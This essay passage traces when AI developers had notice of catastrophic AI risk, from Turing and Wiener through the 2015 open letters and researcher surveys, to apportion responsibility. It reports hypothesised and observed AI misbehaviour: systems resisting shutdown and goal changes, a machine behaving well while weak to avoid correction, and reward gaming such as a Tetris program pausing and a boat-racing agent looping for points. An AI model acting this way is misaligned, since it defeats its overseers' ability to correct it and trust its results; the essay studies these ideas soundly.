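Some founders of frontier laboratories wrote about the danger before or soon after they started them. In 2011, a year after the founding of DeepMind, its co-founder Shane Legg answered questions about AI risk for the discussion site LessWrong. In one answer, quoted in a 2017 Business Insider article that survives in NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, Legg thought that eventually "human extinction will probably occur, and technology will likely play a part". But he added that extinction within a year of human-level AI would be very different from extinction within a million years, and the quoted passage gives no probability for either.

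TIME reports that in the same interview, Legg put a 50% chance on human-level machine intelligence by 2028. The computer scientist Michael Littman gave 2062 as his 50% date in *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, and put the chance of human extinction from badly done AI at "epsilon", meaning almost zero. According to TIME, most AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent people in the field, dismissed Legg's predictions until 2023.

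A developer who consulted leading experts in 2011 would probably have been reassured. Legg could not use their doubts as an excuse if he thought the danger was serious, because recklessness depends on what a person himself believes. If each developer had its own start date, DeepMind's might be earlier than that of a competitor founded in the same year by someone who, like Littman, did not think the danger was serious.

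Sam Altman made a much more direct statement in February 2015, ten months before the launch of OpenAI, in a blog post titled *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He wrote that a machine pursuing some unrelated goal might wipe people out because it could use the resources they need, and that programs often achieve their goals in ways their programmers did not predict. He admitted that nobody could say how far off such machines were, but thought it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to dismiss the problem because they seemed distant. Of the four questions for a warning, the post fully answers the one about harm and at least outlines an answer to the one about mechanism.

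*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects early OpenAI correspondence that became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and OpenAI's own blog posts. In June 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that "safety should be a first-class requirement" of the planned laboratory. In November he proposed that the laboratory's board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

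In a more revealing exchange on 2 January 2016, Musk forwarded his colleagues a message from someone outside OpenAI, who wrote that publishing AI research openly might make the world less safe. Within an hour Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, had accurately restated the concern that if AI improved very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, openness would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that for now sharing was the right strategy for recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup."

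This material calls for caution because the parties to a lawsuit and a company defending its reputation chose much of what became public. Altman was also writing to a potential donor who was known to fear AI, so he had a motive to emphasise safety. But Altman's blog post came before that correspondence, and Sutskever's reply shows that Sutskever understood a specific danger, whatever weight he gave it. The founders also discussed the danger in private before their companies had any products, which counts against the claim that AI companies invented it as advertising.

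Later statements were milder. OpenAI wrote in its charter, which The Next Web (2018) reported on 10 April 2018, that it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. The charter doesn't mention extinction, so taken alone it is weaker evidence of notice than Altman's essay. But it was company policy rather than one man's opinion, so it shows that the firm itself was aware of the concern.

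Anthropic has no period of ignorance to excuse. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company was founded because AI might have an enormous effect and "we aren't confident it will go well". It acknowledges good reasons to be sceptical of such claims, but says there is enough evidence to prepare seriously. Although this account came some two years after the founding, it explains why the founders started the company, and they had little reason to exaggerate how early they were worried.

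These founders' defence is that they were right to build despite the danger, so they would not plead ignorance. Altman told Musk in May 2015 that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in a statement on a US Senate website that safety research on frontier systems is necessary, and gave this as a major reason the company exists. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Greg Brockman and Sutskever wrote that stopping the technology would require something like global surveillance, and that even this might fail.

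If they are right, the risk was justified and they were not reckless. They may still owe compensation for the harm, even if they are not to blame for it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who breaks into a locked cabin to survive a blizzard and burns the owner's furniture. He does nothing wrong, but most people think he should pay for the furniture. A laboratory that took a justified risk with other people's lives could owe a share of the costs for the same reason.

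### xAI and its founder

The *Superintelligence FAQ* recounts that Elon Musk had called superintelligence "our greatest existential threat" and given $10 million to study the danger. In 2016 he wrote, in reply to a reporter's question about AI, that it would be foolish to assume that so powerful a technology had only one edge. He started his own laboratory, xAI, in 2023, according to *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Should the start date for xAI's responsibility reflect what Musk had known for years, or only what the firm learned after it was founded?

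For most purposes, it makes no difference whether Musk's earlier warnings count as xAI's knowledge, because xAI did nothing before 2023. A count that starts in 2015 or 2020 includes everything the firm has done, so its total is the same either way.

Musk's earlier warnings about AI matter if a scheme gives each new firm its own start date, such as the day it completes its first risk assessment. xAI could then ask for an excused period while it learned about dangers that Musk, its founder, had been describing in public. Allowing this would be a mistake, because a company acts through the people who run it. If what they already knew didn't count when they set up a new company, any developer could claim ignorance again by incorporating a new one. xAI's other investors have no strong complaint about counting Musk's knowledge, since his warnings were public.

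It would be just as odd if a firm lost knowledge when the person who had it left. After Musk withdrew from OpenAI, the firm still knew about the message he had forwarded in January 2016. The sensible rule is that a firm acquires the knowledge of anyone with authority to direct its work and keeps it after they leave.

Past conduct needs a different rule. Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and some of that presumably paid for research. Adding this research to xAI's total would count it twice, once for each firm. If Musk owes anything for it, he owes it as a donor to OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) quotes OpenAI's complaint that he "started a competitor", but that complaint is about loyalty and doesn't affect the total.

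### Staff, investors, chip suppliers and governments

Anthropic raises the same question on a larger scale, because many of its founders came from OpenAI. Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* quotes a Financial Times report that the split followed disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. The founders brought their understanding of the risk with them, so Anthropic had notice of it from its first day. But the computation they used at OpenAI still counts as OpenAI's contribution.

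A junior engineer who reads about AI risk at home doesn't put her employer on notice unless she tells someone who can act on it. Exxon's managers, who received the 1982 briefing, are therefore a better model for whose knowledge counts than its laboratory technicians. Still, researchers moved between AI laboratories so often that the laboratories' separate start dates may be close together. In OpenAI's first months, its founders were fighting off counteroffers from DeepMind and trying to recruit from Google and Facebook. It is hard to believe that a concern well known at one of these firms was unheard of at the others.

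Investors can usually learn whatever a company publishes. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI a year after OpenAI said in its charter that it feared a race without adequate precautions, so Microsoft could reasonably have been expected to know of that fear. The case for an earlier date is weaker. A draft agreement from September 2016 offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million, but its terms cover prices, capacity and publicity, and don't show what Microsoft thought about risk. Musk argued in court that Microsoft "knew all along", but the allegation was about OpenAI's nonprofit mission (The Daily Record, *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims without ruling on what anyone had known.

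A chip supplier knows less when it sells ordinary hardware to thousands of customers than when it designs a product for one. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted OpenAI to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, and the company was discussing a merger with the chip firm Cerebras. A supplier in talks like these can ask what the machines are for. The oil case offers a parallel, since Supran and colleagues note that electric utilities, General Motors and Ford knew about global warming by the 1970s. A scheme that includes suppliers must still avoid counting the same computation in full against each of the chip maker, the cloud provider and the laboratory.

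Governments have the least excuse for not investigating, since they can order studies and summon witnesses. But they may hold a hearing on AI without learning about the risk of catastrophe. On 18 April 2018, eight days after the report of OpenAI's charter, Jack Clark (2018) of OpenAI addressed a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. He said he would concentrate on ethics, jobs, and the measurement and forecasting of AI progress. From that introduction, a member of Congress would have learned that AI was important, but would have had to read the charter or Altman's blog to learn what worried the people building it.

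### Does this punish firms for looking?

If each party's count began when it actually learned of the danger, a laboratory that studied the risk and wrote down its findings would owe more than an equally large one that never looked. Lawyers would advise developers not to fund safety research, or at least not to discuss it in writing. The Exxon study shows how research could count against the company that did it. Supran and colleagues chose Exxon partly because its research programme was well documented and had left the largest public collection of projections. An oil firm that had done no climate research would have had no projections for them to test.

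The usual reply is that wilful ignorance counts as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patent problems without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court treated the company as if it had known of the patent. Under the Court's test, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A developer that cancelled a safety study because it feared the results might meet this test, but mere indifference would not, and indifference is probably the more common failing.

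The objective standard of negligence law also deals with indifference. Responsibility would start on the same date for everyone building frontier systems, whether or not they had looked into the risks, so a firm would gain nothing by staying uninformed.

The remaining case is a firm that discovers a risk before its competitors could be expected to. Counting its responsibility from the day of discovery would partly restore the penalty for investigating. A better rule would give the firm an earlier start date than its competitors only if it concealed the finding. If it published promptly, everyone would have notice, and the count would start for all of them at the same time.

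The table shows the results for two imaginary laboratories that use equal amounts of training compute every year until the end of 2024. Laboratory A finds credible evidence of a grave risk at the start of 2018. Laboratory B does not look, and learns of the risk only at the start of 2023. A competent developer should have recognised the risk by the start of 2020.

| Rule | A counts from | B counts from | A's share of the total |
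|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | 2018 | 2023 | 78% |
| Should have known, and A publishes at once | 2018 | 2018 | 50% |
| Should have known, and A conceals its finding | 2018 | 2020 | 58% |

The 78% is an extreme case, because real training compute has grown very quickly. If both laboratories tripled their use each year, A's share under the actual-knowledge rule would be only 53%, since most of the total would come from the last two years. Growth therefore removes much of the financial penalty for looking, and much of the penalty for concealment, so a scheme meant to deter concealment would need a separate charge.

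An objective standard also has a weakness, because people judging the past tend to think a danger was more obvious than it was. Mark Zuckerberg is a useful test case. In 2016 he said the idea that AI was a huge danger "seems farfetched to me and much less likely than disasters due to widespread disease". He had plainly heard the warnings, and nothing in his remarks suggests that he avoided finding out more. He disagreed with the warnings, as many AI researchers did at the time, and anyone applying the standard honestly has to give that disagreement some weight.

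But he was comparing probabilities, and under Hand's formula a danger can be much less likely than an epidemic and still justify a safety programme. His remark might justify a decision in 2016 to keep building, but it would not justify spending nothing on safety.

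## Testing the early warnings, 1951 to 2014

People had been warning about the danger of AI for 65 years when Mark Zuckerberg called it far-fetched in 2016. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, was among the first. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme in Manchester, he argued that machines able to learn would soon surpass human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a milder passage from the same year, in which Turing supposed that people might keep the machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, but thought that the species would still feel humbled. Turing did not say how much damage a loss of control would do, or how a builder should prevent it.

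### Wiener, and the man whose program he cited

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a much fuller argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He adapted the paper for the journal *Science* from a lecture from the previous December.

Wiener first argued that a machine can work so fast that it finishes its task long before anyone understands how, so criticism may come too late to be of use. He added that learning makes this worse, because the designer of a machine that adjusts its own strategy knows less and less about what it is doing. His evidence was a checkers program at IBM that, after 10 to 20 hours of training, could beat the man who had written it.

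He then raised the problem of literal obedience. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles. A machine trained on war games might win "a nominal victory on points" and lose the country, if the scoring left out national survival. So when people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they need to be sure its purpose is the one they really want. Sam Altman made much the same point about machines pursuing unrelated goals in a 2015 blog post.

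Wiener's warning reached well beyond the readers of *Science*. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces newspaper stories about it. Wiener also told U.S. News & World Report, in the interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, that there was "definitely" a danger of computers getting the upper hand.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the checkers program, published a refutation of Wiener's article in *Science* later in 1960. In a passage that Freethink quotes, he wrote that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Wiener had already rejected that idea in his article, arguing that Samuel's program surprised the people who played against it.

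*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article for *Fortune*, gives Samuel's reasons more clearly. Samuel accepted that machines would one day modify their own rules and even design more powerful machines. But he thought people would first have to show them how, which would require a better understanding of intelligence than people had then. Anyone who knew enough to build such a machine would therefore also know enough to control it. He allowed one exception, a machine as complex as a brain, which might act independently. He thought building one was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night.

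Samuel's answer probably wasn't due to his employer, IBM, having an interest in selling computers. Writing from Stanford in comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) still thought that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation and that his fears were "largely unjustified".

### The intelligence explosion

In 1965, I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, a process Good called an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention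 people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", as reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*.

Good (1959) had been blunter in a report for IBM, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He expected that once machines were designing machines, the result would be either a Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the matter. He thought it important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

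Good's work has two weaknesses as a warning to builders. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so a developer who believed him would have hurried to build one. His dates were also wrong. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, guessed 1978, and organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* includes a later forecast that the machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century.

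The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge revived the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era soon afterwards, with extinction as one possibility. He doubted that anyone could keep such a machine confined. He also argued that fear would not stop the work, because every advance in automation gives an advantage to whoever makes it first.

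In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a paper on existential risks, meaning risks that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently ruin its prospects. He included badly programmed superintelligence among them. His example was a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which few engineers read.

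Two papers published in 2008 explained how a machine with an ordinary goal could become dangerous. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued that a sufficiently advanced system with almost any goal would tend to protect itself, acquire resources and resist changes to the goal, because these help it succeed. Even a chess-playing robot would have a reason to avoid being switched off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, wrote that an AI need not hate people to kill them, since they are made of atoms it could use for something else. He warned against expecting a machine to share human motives just because it was intelligent. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, stated that the institute aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

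Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gathered these arguments and added that a machine with harmful aims might behave well while it was weak, since bad behaviour would get it switched off or altered. This matters a good deal for notice, because good results in testing would then be poor evidence of safety. The book sold widely and reached builders. Elon Musk recommended it that summer, and Altman praised it in his post six months later.

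### What leading researchers thought in 2009

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society, set up a panel on long-term AI futures in 2008. AAAI asked the panel to consider, among other things, the prospect of machines reaching or surpassing human-level ability. The panel met at Asilomar in California in February 2009, choosing the place partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA.

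Horvitz and Selman (2009), the panel's chairs, reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that there was "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and any large-scale loss of control. The group on long-term concerns suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. The chairs noted that the biologists of 1975 had faced fast and urgent developments, whereas AI researchers were open about finding their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

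The same report records a shared view that more research on understanding and verifying how complex systems behave would be valuable "to minimize unexpected outcomes". Some members wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" properly and estimate how likely one was.

This report is the best evidence of expert opinion before 2014, and it strongly favours the developers of the time. A firm founded in 2010 could have looked up the leading researchers' views and found that they were not worried. The report is a weaker excuse for doing nothing at all, because the sceptics themselves had recommended some precautionary research.

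In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that at the time of the panel, the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist. Five years after the panel, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had begun to work. The ideas behind neural networks dated from the 1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Researchers had not predicted this, and many had given up on neural networks.

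Selman's account undermines Samuel's argument more than any of the warnings did. Samuel thought people were safe because they would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. By 2014 developers were getting results by enlarging networks whose workings they did not understand, which is close to the exception Samuel had dismissed. His reply to Wiener was reasonable in 1960, but a developer who relied on it in 2014 would have had to ignore how the new systems were built.

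### The four questions

| Warning | Which harm? | Mechanism or evidence? | Reach and dissent | Precaution proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | Loss of control | A sketch | Radio listeners; many scientists doubted that machines could think | None |
| Wiener, 1960 | Disaster from a badly chosen purpose | A clear mechanism, with checkers as small-scale evidence | Wide; Samuel rejected it in print | Check the purpose, and keep understanding in step with performance |
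| Good, 1965 | Loss of control | A clear mechanism, no evidence | Specialists | Make the machine docile |
| Vinge, 1993 | Possible extinction | Good's mechanism, plus competition | Futurists and some engineers | None he trusted |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Extinction | An illustration | Few engineers | Study the risk in advance |
| Omohundro and Yudkowsky, 2008 | Resource-seeking machines; extinction | A detailed mechanism, no evidence | A small circle; AAAI's panel was sceptical | Design the goals carefully |
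| Bostrom, 2014 | Extinction | The most detailed mechanism, little evidence | Wide, including builders; experts divided | Solve the control problem first |

The case for notice is that builders can't plausibly claim they weren't warned. One of the best-known mathematicians in the world described the mechanism in a leading journal in 1960, and later writers spent half a century working out the steps. Early warnings also still counted for later builders, since a company that opened in 2010 could read everything in the table up to that year, and specialists who set out to build thinking machines are just the people one would expect to read it. By 2014 builders would also have struggled to dismiss the danger as negligible. In a survey that Bostrom ran with Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013, respondents put the chance that high-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity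 at about one in three. The sample included people who attended conferences on the subject, so it probably leaned towards concern. But even a chance a thousand times smaller would exceed the break-even chance of 1 in 25,000 for the $200 million safety programme imagined earlier.

However, the early warnings were about machines that did not exist. Nobody could test whether Good's ultraintelligent machine would be docile. Burck made a similar complaint in 1964 about a different warning, on the misuse of computers for important decisions. He thought it came from "supposition and extrapolation" and not from experience. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether artificial general intelligence would transform society are still largely philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change. If so, two well-informed people could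 have agreed on every technical fact in 2005 and still disagreed about the danger, and it would be unfair to call the sceptic negligent.

Hindsight also makes the list in the table look better than it should. According to Burck, commentators in 1964 worried most that computers would cause intolerable unemployment, and an engineer of that decade had no easy way to tell which warning people would still be discussing sixty years later. The predictions that people could check had done badly. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty.

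For most of the period, the argument that the warnings did not give builders notice is stronger. Wiener gave builders a reason to investigate, but the best-placed expert of the day answered him with arguments that others could reasonably accept. The 2014 book has a much better claim to have given notice, because it reached the people concerned after the main reason for dismissing earlier warnings had stopped being true. It still lacked evidence from working systems, and Selman found no consensus on what to do even among researchers who had changed their minds.

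### What Arrhenius had that Good lacked

Svante Arrhenius's 1896 paper fails the first question because he expected a warmer world to be more pleasant. It does better on the second than anything in the table. He calculated how much a given proportional change in atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the ground in a series of latitude bands. For a doubling, he got 5 or 6°C, compared with a modern best estimate of about 3°C.

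The physicist Knut Ångström challenged that number in 1900. He reported laboratory measurements suggesting that extra carbon dioxide would make little difference, because the gas already in the air absorbed almost all the heat it could. He was wrong because he had neglected what happens in the thin upper atmosphere, but most scientists accepted his objection for decades. Better measurements and early computers had largely settled the argument by the 1950s. So a calculation gives people a way to settle an argument about a danger, but it doesn't guarantee that they will recognize the danger quickly.

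Nobody in 1965 could have tested Good's "intelligence explosion" in a laboratory the way Ångström tested Arrhenius's claim about carbon dioxide, because there was no agreed quantity to measure. That is presumably why some members of AAAI's panel were still asking for a definition in 2009.

Wiener's point about literal obedience was easier to test, at least on a small scale. In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy wrote software that taught itself to play old Nintendo games by making numbers in the machine's memory go up. When it was about to lose at Tetris, it paused the game and left it paused, which is the kind of behaviour Wiener had described. But Murphy presented the work at a conference known for joke papers, and a program that pauses Tetris to avoid losing is very weak evidence that future programs will endanger people.

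Anyone who thinks 1896 is too early a start date for coal will therefore find it hard to defend 1960 or 1965 for AI. The main difference in favour of the AI dates is that Wiener and Good named a harm, but they couldn't show that it was likely or even estimate roughly how likely it was.

### Blame when there is little to count

Moving the start date from 2015 back to 1960 could change what people deserve blame for, but it would add almost nothing to any developer's share of the cost. Training compute has grown so steeply that the early years hardly affect the total.

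Suppose two developers train equally large models in 2020 and neither spends anything on safety. The head of one read *Superintelligence* in 2014, found its argument persuasive and did nothing for six years. The head of the other first heard the argument in 2019. An index based on compute assigns them equal shares of responsibility, but the first developer had five more years to hire safety researchers or slow down, so it can't use lack of time as an excuse.

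An early date also includes conduct that a count of arithmetic operations leaves out, such as founding a laboratory without a safety plan or discouraging students from working on the subject. On William FitzPatrick's view, a long run of missed opportunities to learn makes ignorance harder to excuse if a vice explains why people missed them.

But blame of this kind has to be assessed person by person. Shane Legg had thought about extinction by the time of his 2011 interview, so the early literature is relevant to judging him. A researcher of the same age who had read Horvitz and Selman's report and gone back to work had consulted the most authoritative source available, and would be hard to call arrogant or lazy.

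## Testing the 2015 open letters and the years after them

By the end of 2014 builders had a detailed argument that AI might kill everyone, but few prominent AI researchers had publicly asked for work on the problem. In January 2015 many did so by signing an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce threats to human survival. In July the institute published another letter, about autonomous weapons. The letters concern different harms, so anyone who proposes 2015 as a start date has to choose between them.

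### The January letter and its attachment

The January letter followed a conference that the institute held in Puerto Rico. According to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter by 11 January. More than 11,000 people eventually signed it.

The letter itself, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is short and optimistic. Its signatories thought AI might help end disease and poverty, and wanted research on how to gain such benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". They also wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not mention extinction, catastrophe, or machines more intelligent than people.

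A reader had to open the attached document to learn what the pitfalls were. In the version dated 23 January, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gave about half its space to near-term matters such as unemployment, privacy and the law on self-driving cars. It illustrated Wiener's problem of literal obedience with a robot vacuum cleaner that, if ordered to clean up as much dirt as possible, could keep emptying its container and cleaning up the same dirt.

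The other half concerns systems that might one day surpass people at most cognitive tasks. The three researchers cited Omohundro's argument that such a system would tend to protect itself and gather resources. They also quoted the AAAI panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion and, just after it, a Stanford study's concern that superintelligent systems might not follow human wishes and "would threaten humanity".

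Their case for acting early resembles Hand's formula. They argued that few researchers would claim with great confidence that the chance of building such systems was negligible, and that eminent scientists had made this mistake before, as when Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933. Like home insurance, a modest research programme is worthwhile if the chance is merely non-negligible. But they meant the chance that AI research would succeed, and they gave no figure for the chance of disaster.

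All three co-founders of DeepMind (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman) signed the letter. So did Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, and Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft. Other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever (then at Google) and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. The institute's list of prominent signatories doesn't include Sam Altman, Dario Amodei (later head of Anthropic) or Andrew Ng of the Chinese search company Baidu, though they could be among the thousands of other names. Altman published his own essay on the danger a month later, so whether he signed hardly matters.

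Signing the letter doesn't prove that someone read the attachment, but Hassabis had given feedback on it, so he can hardly have missed the part about losing control of AI.

### The weapons letter

Tegmark (2015) reported in *Open letter on AI weapons* that Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, another AI professor, announced the July letter at a conference in Buenos Aires. The letter concerns weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention, such as armed quadcopters that search for people who fit a description. In the text reproduced by Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign for a ban, the signatories predicted that these weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for terrorists and dictators, and asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The campaign counted 20,171 signatories, including 2,981 AI and robotics researchers.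 Hassabis and Musk were among the best known.

The July 2015 letter is about autonomous weapons and says nothing about general AI. Its date would be a natural start date if governments ever share the cost of an arms race in those weapons, but it can't be the start date for the risk that people lose control of AI altogether.

The July letter is still a useful comparison because some of the people who had written about "pitfalls" six months earlier used it to describe another danger bluntly and ask for a ban. A laboratory could argue that they would have been equally blunt in January if they had thought general AI comparably dangerous. That is a fair inference about many of the signatories, although the organisers also had a reason to choose mild wording that thousands of people could accept.

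### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng had built AI systems at Google before he moved to Baidu. In an interview in Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015), published on 27 February, he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. The fuller text in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* adds that he saw no realistic path from the software of the day to a machine that turned against people, and thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms. He pointed to machine translation programs, which had been trained on far more parallel Chinese and English text than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people did. He thought evil machines might come in hundreds or thousands of years, but said "it's just not productive to work on that right now". A year later, Higginbotham's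 *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016) reported on a talk in which he made the Mars comparison again.

A careful developer could reasonably have accepted Ng's view that the danger was remote and seen no need to stop building. But his view depended on the state of the technology, so anyone who relied on it had to keep checking whether it still held. In September 2016, Google's researchers reported that a neural network made on average 60% fewer translation errors than the company's older system. This weakened Ng's main example but didn't refute him, because the network still needed far more text than a child does.

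His claim that nobody could usefully work on the problem was doubtful even in 2015. The priorities document listed dozens of research topics, and the Future of Life Institute soon gave $6.5 million to 37 researchers, according to its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. Very little other money was available. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of the two main institutes in the field at about $1 million each. Suppose $6.5 million of research would remove only one-hundredth of the chance of an accident that killed a million people. If that loss is valued at $10 trillion, as it was earlier, the research would be worth its cost as long as the chance of the accident was above about 1 in 15,000. Ng's comparison doesn't show that the chance was lower than that.

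Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had signed the January letter, also thought the danger was remote. In MIT Technology Review's *No, the Experts Don’t Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (2016), he blamed Nick Bostrom's influence for frightening headlines. Etzioni had asked Fellows of AAAI when superintelligence would arrive, and 92.5% of the 80 who replied chose either "more than 25 years" or "never". Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered in the same magazine, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, that he had not addressed Bostrom's argument for the danger. His poll was about timing, and a machine that arrives in thirty years can still be dangerous. But the poll does show that eminent researchers agreed with a developer in 2016 who thought there was plenty of time.

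### From a cleaning robot to GPT-2

In June 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four coauthors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Amodei and Olah were then at Google, and one coauthor, John Schulman, was at OpenAI. Two others, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the January 2015 letter as students.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) described five ways a learning system could cause an accident, using a cleaning robot as the example. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it to avoid doing so. It might earn its reward by covering a mess to hide it from itself. It might do poor work wherever its owner had no time to check, try something dangerous while learning, such as putting a wet mop into an electrical socket, or use methods learned in an office on a factory floor. The paper suggested experiments for each problem. It deliberately left out catastrophe,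 on the grounds that discussion of superintelligent machines with bad goals tended to become speculative.

Six months later Amodei and Jack Clark, both by then at OpenAI, described a real case of a program earning rewards without doing what its designers intended. OpenAI had trained it to play a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points. The program never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly. Like the Tetris program that paused to avoid losing, it only played a game, but it came from a laboratory whose stated aim was to build general AI and whose staff expected to use similar training methods on much more capable systems.

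At a conference the Future of Life Institute held at Asilomar in January 2017, participants adopted 23 principles for AI, each supported by at least 90% of them. One principle is that risks from AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", need planning and mitigation in proportion to their expected impact. Another is that competing teams should avoid cutting corners on safety. Hassabis and Sutskever both signed. The principles give no mechanism for the risk and no estimate of it, so they are poor evidence that it was real. But a laboratory head who signed them had accepted in writing that catastrophe was something to plan for, which nobody had done merely by signing the January 2015 letter.

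*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report by Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors, including Amodei and Clark, is about deliberate harm. It looks about five years ahead at what criminals, terrorists and governments might do with AI, such as automating email fraud or faking video. OpenAI acted on a similar worry in February 2019, when it held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 in case people used it for fake news, spam or impersonation. It then released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers had thought OpenAI was exaggerating, and the outcome gave them some support. The GPT-2 release provides little evidence about loss of control, but it shows that a developer could delay a release by nine months for safety and stay in business.

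By 2020 at least one technical agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, referred to human survival in its title. It presents many of its research directions as approaches to the priorities in the 2015 document, which suggests that the document's questions were still open.

### What researchers believed in 2016 and 2022

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed machine learning researchers about the danger in 2016 and again in summer 2022. Each time it contacted people with recent papers at NeurIPS and ICML, the field's two leading conferences. It asked them to suppose that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

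| | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invited | 1,634 | About 4,270 |
| Replies | About 350 (21%) | 738 (17%) |
| Median probability of "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% |
| Wanted society to give safety research more priority | 49% | 69% |

Grace's *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (2017) charted each respondent's 2016 answers to show the range of opinion, because published quotations show only what the most vocal researchers think. According to *Why Don't AI Researchers Panic?* (2017), the respondents disagreed about whether a 5% chance of disaster made this an important problem to work on. About 70% thought the difficulty of giving a very capable machine the right goals was at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought work on it was less valuable at the time than work on other problems in AI.

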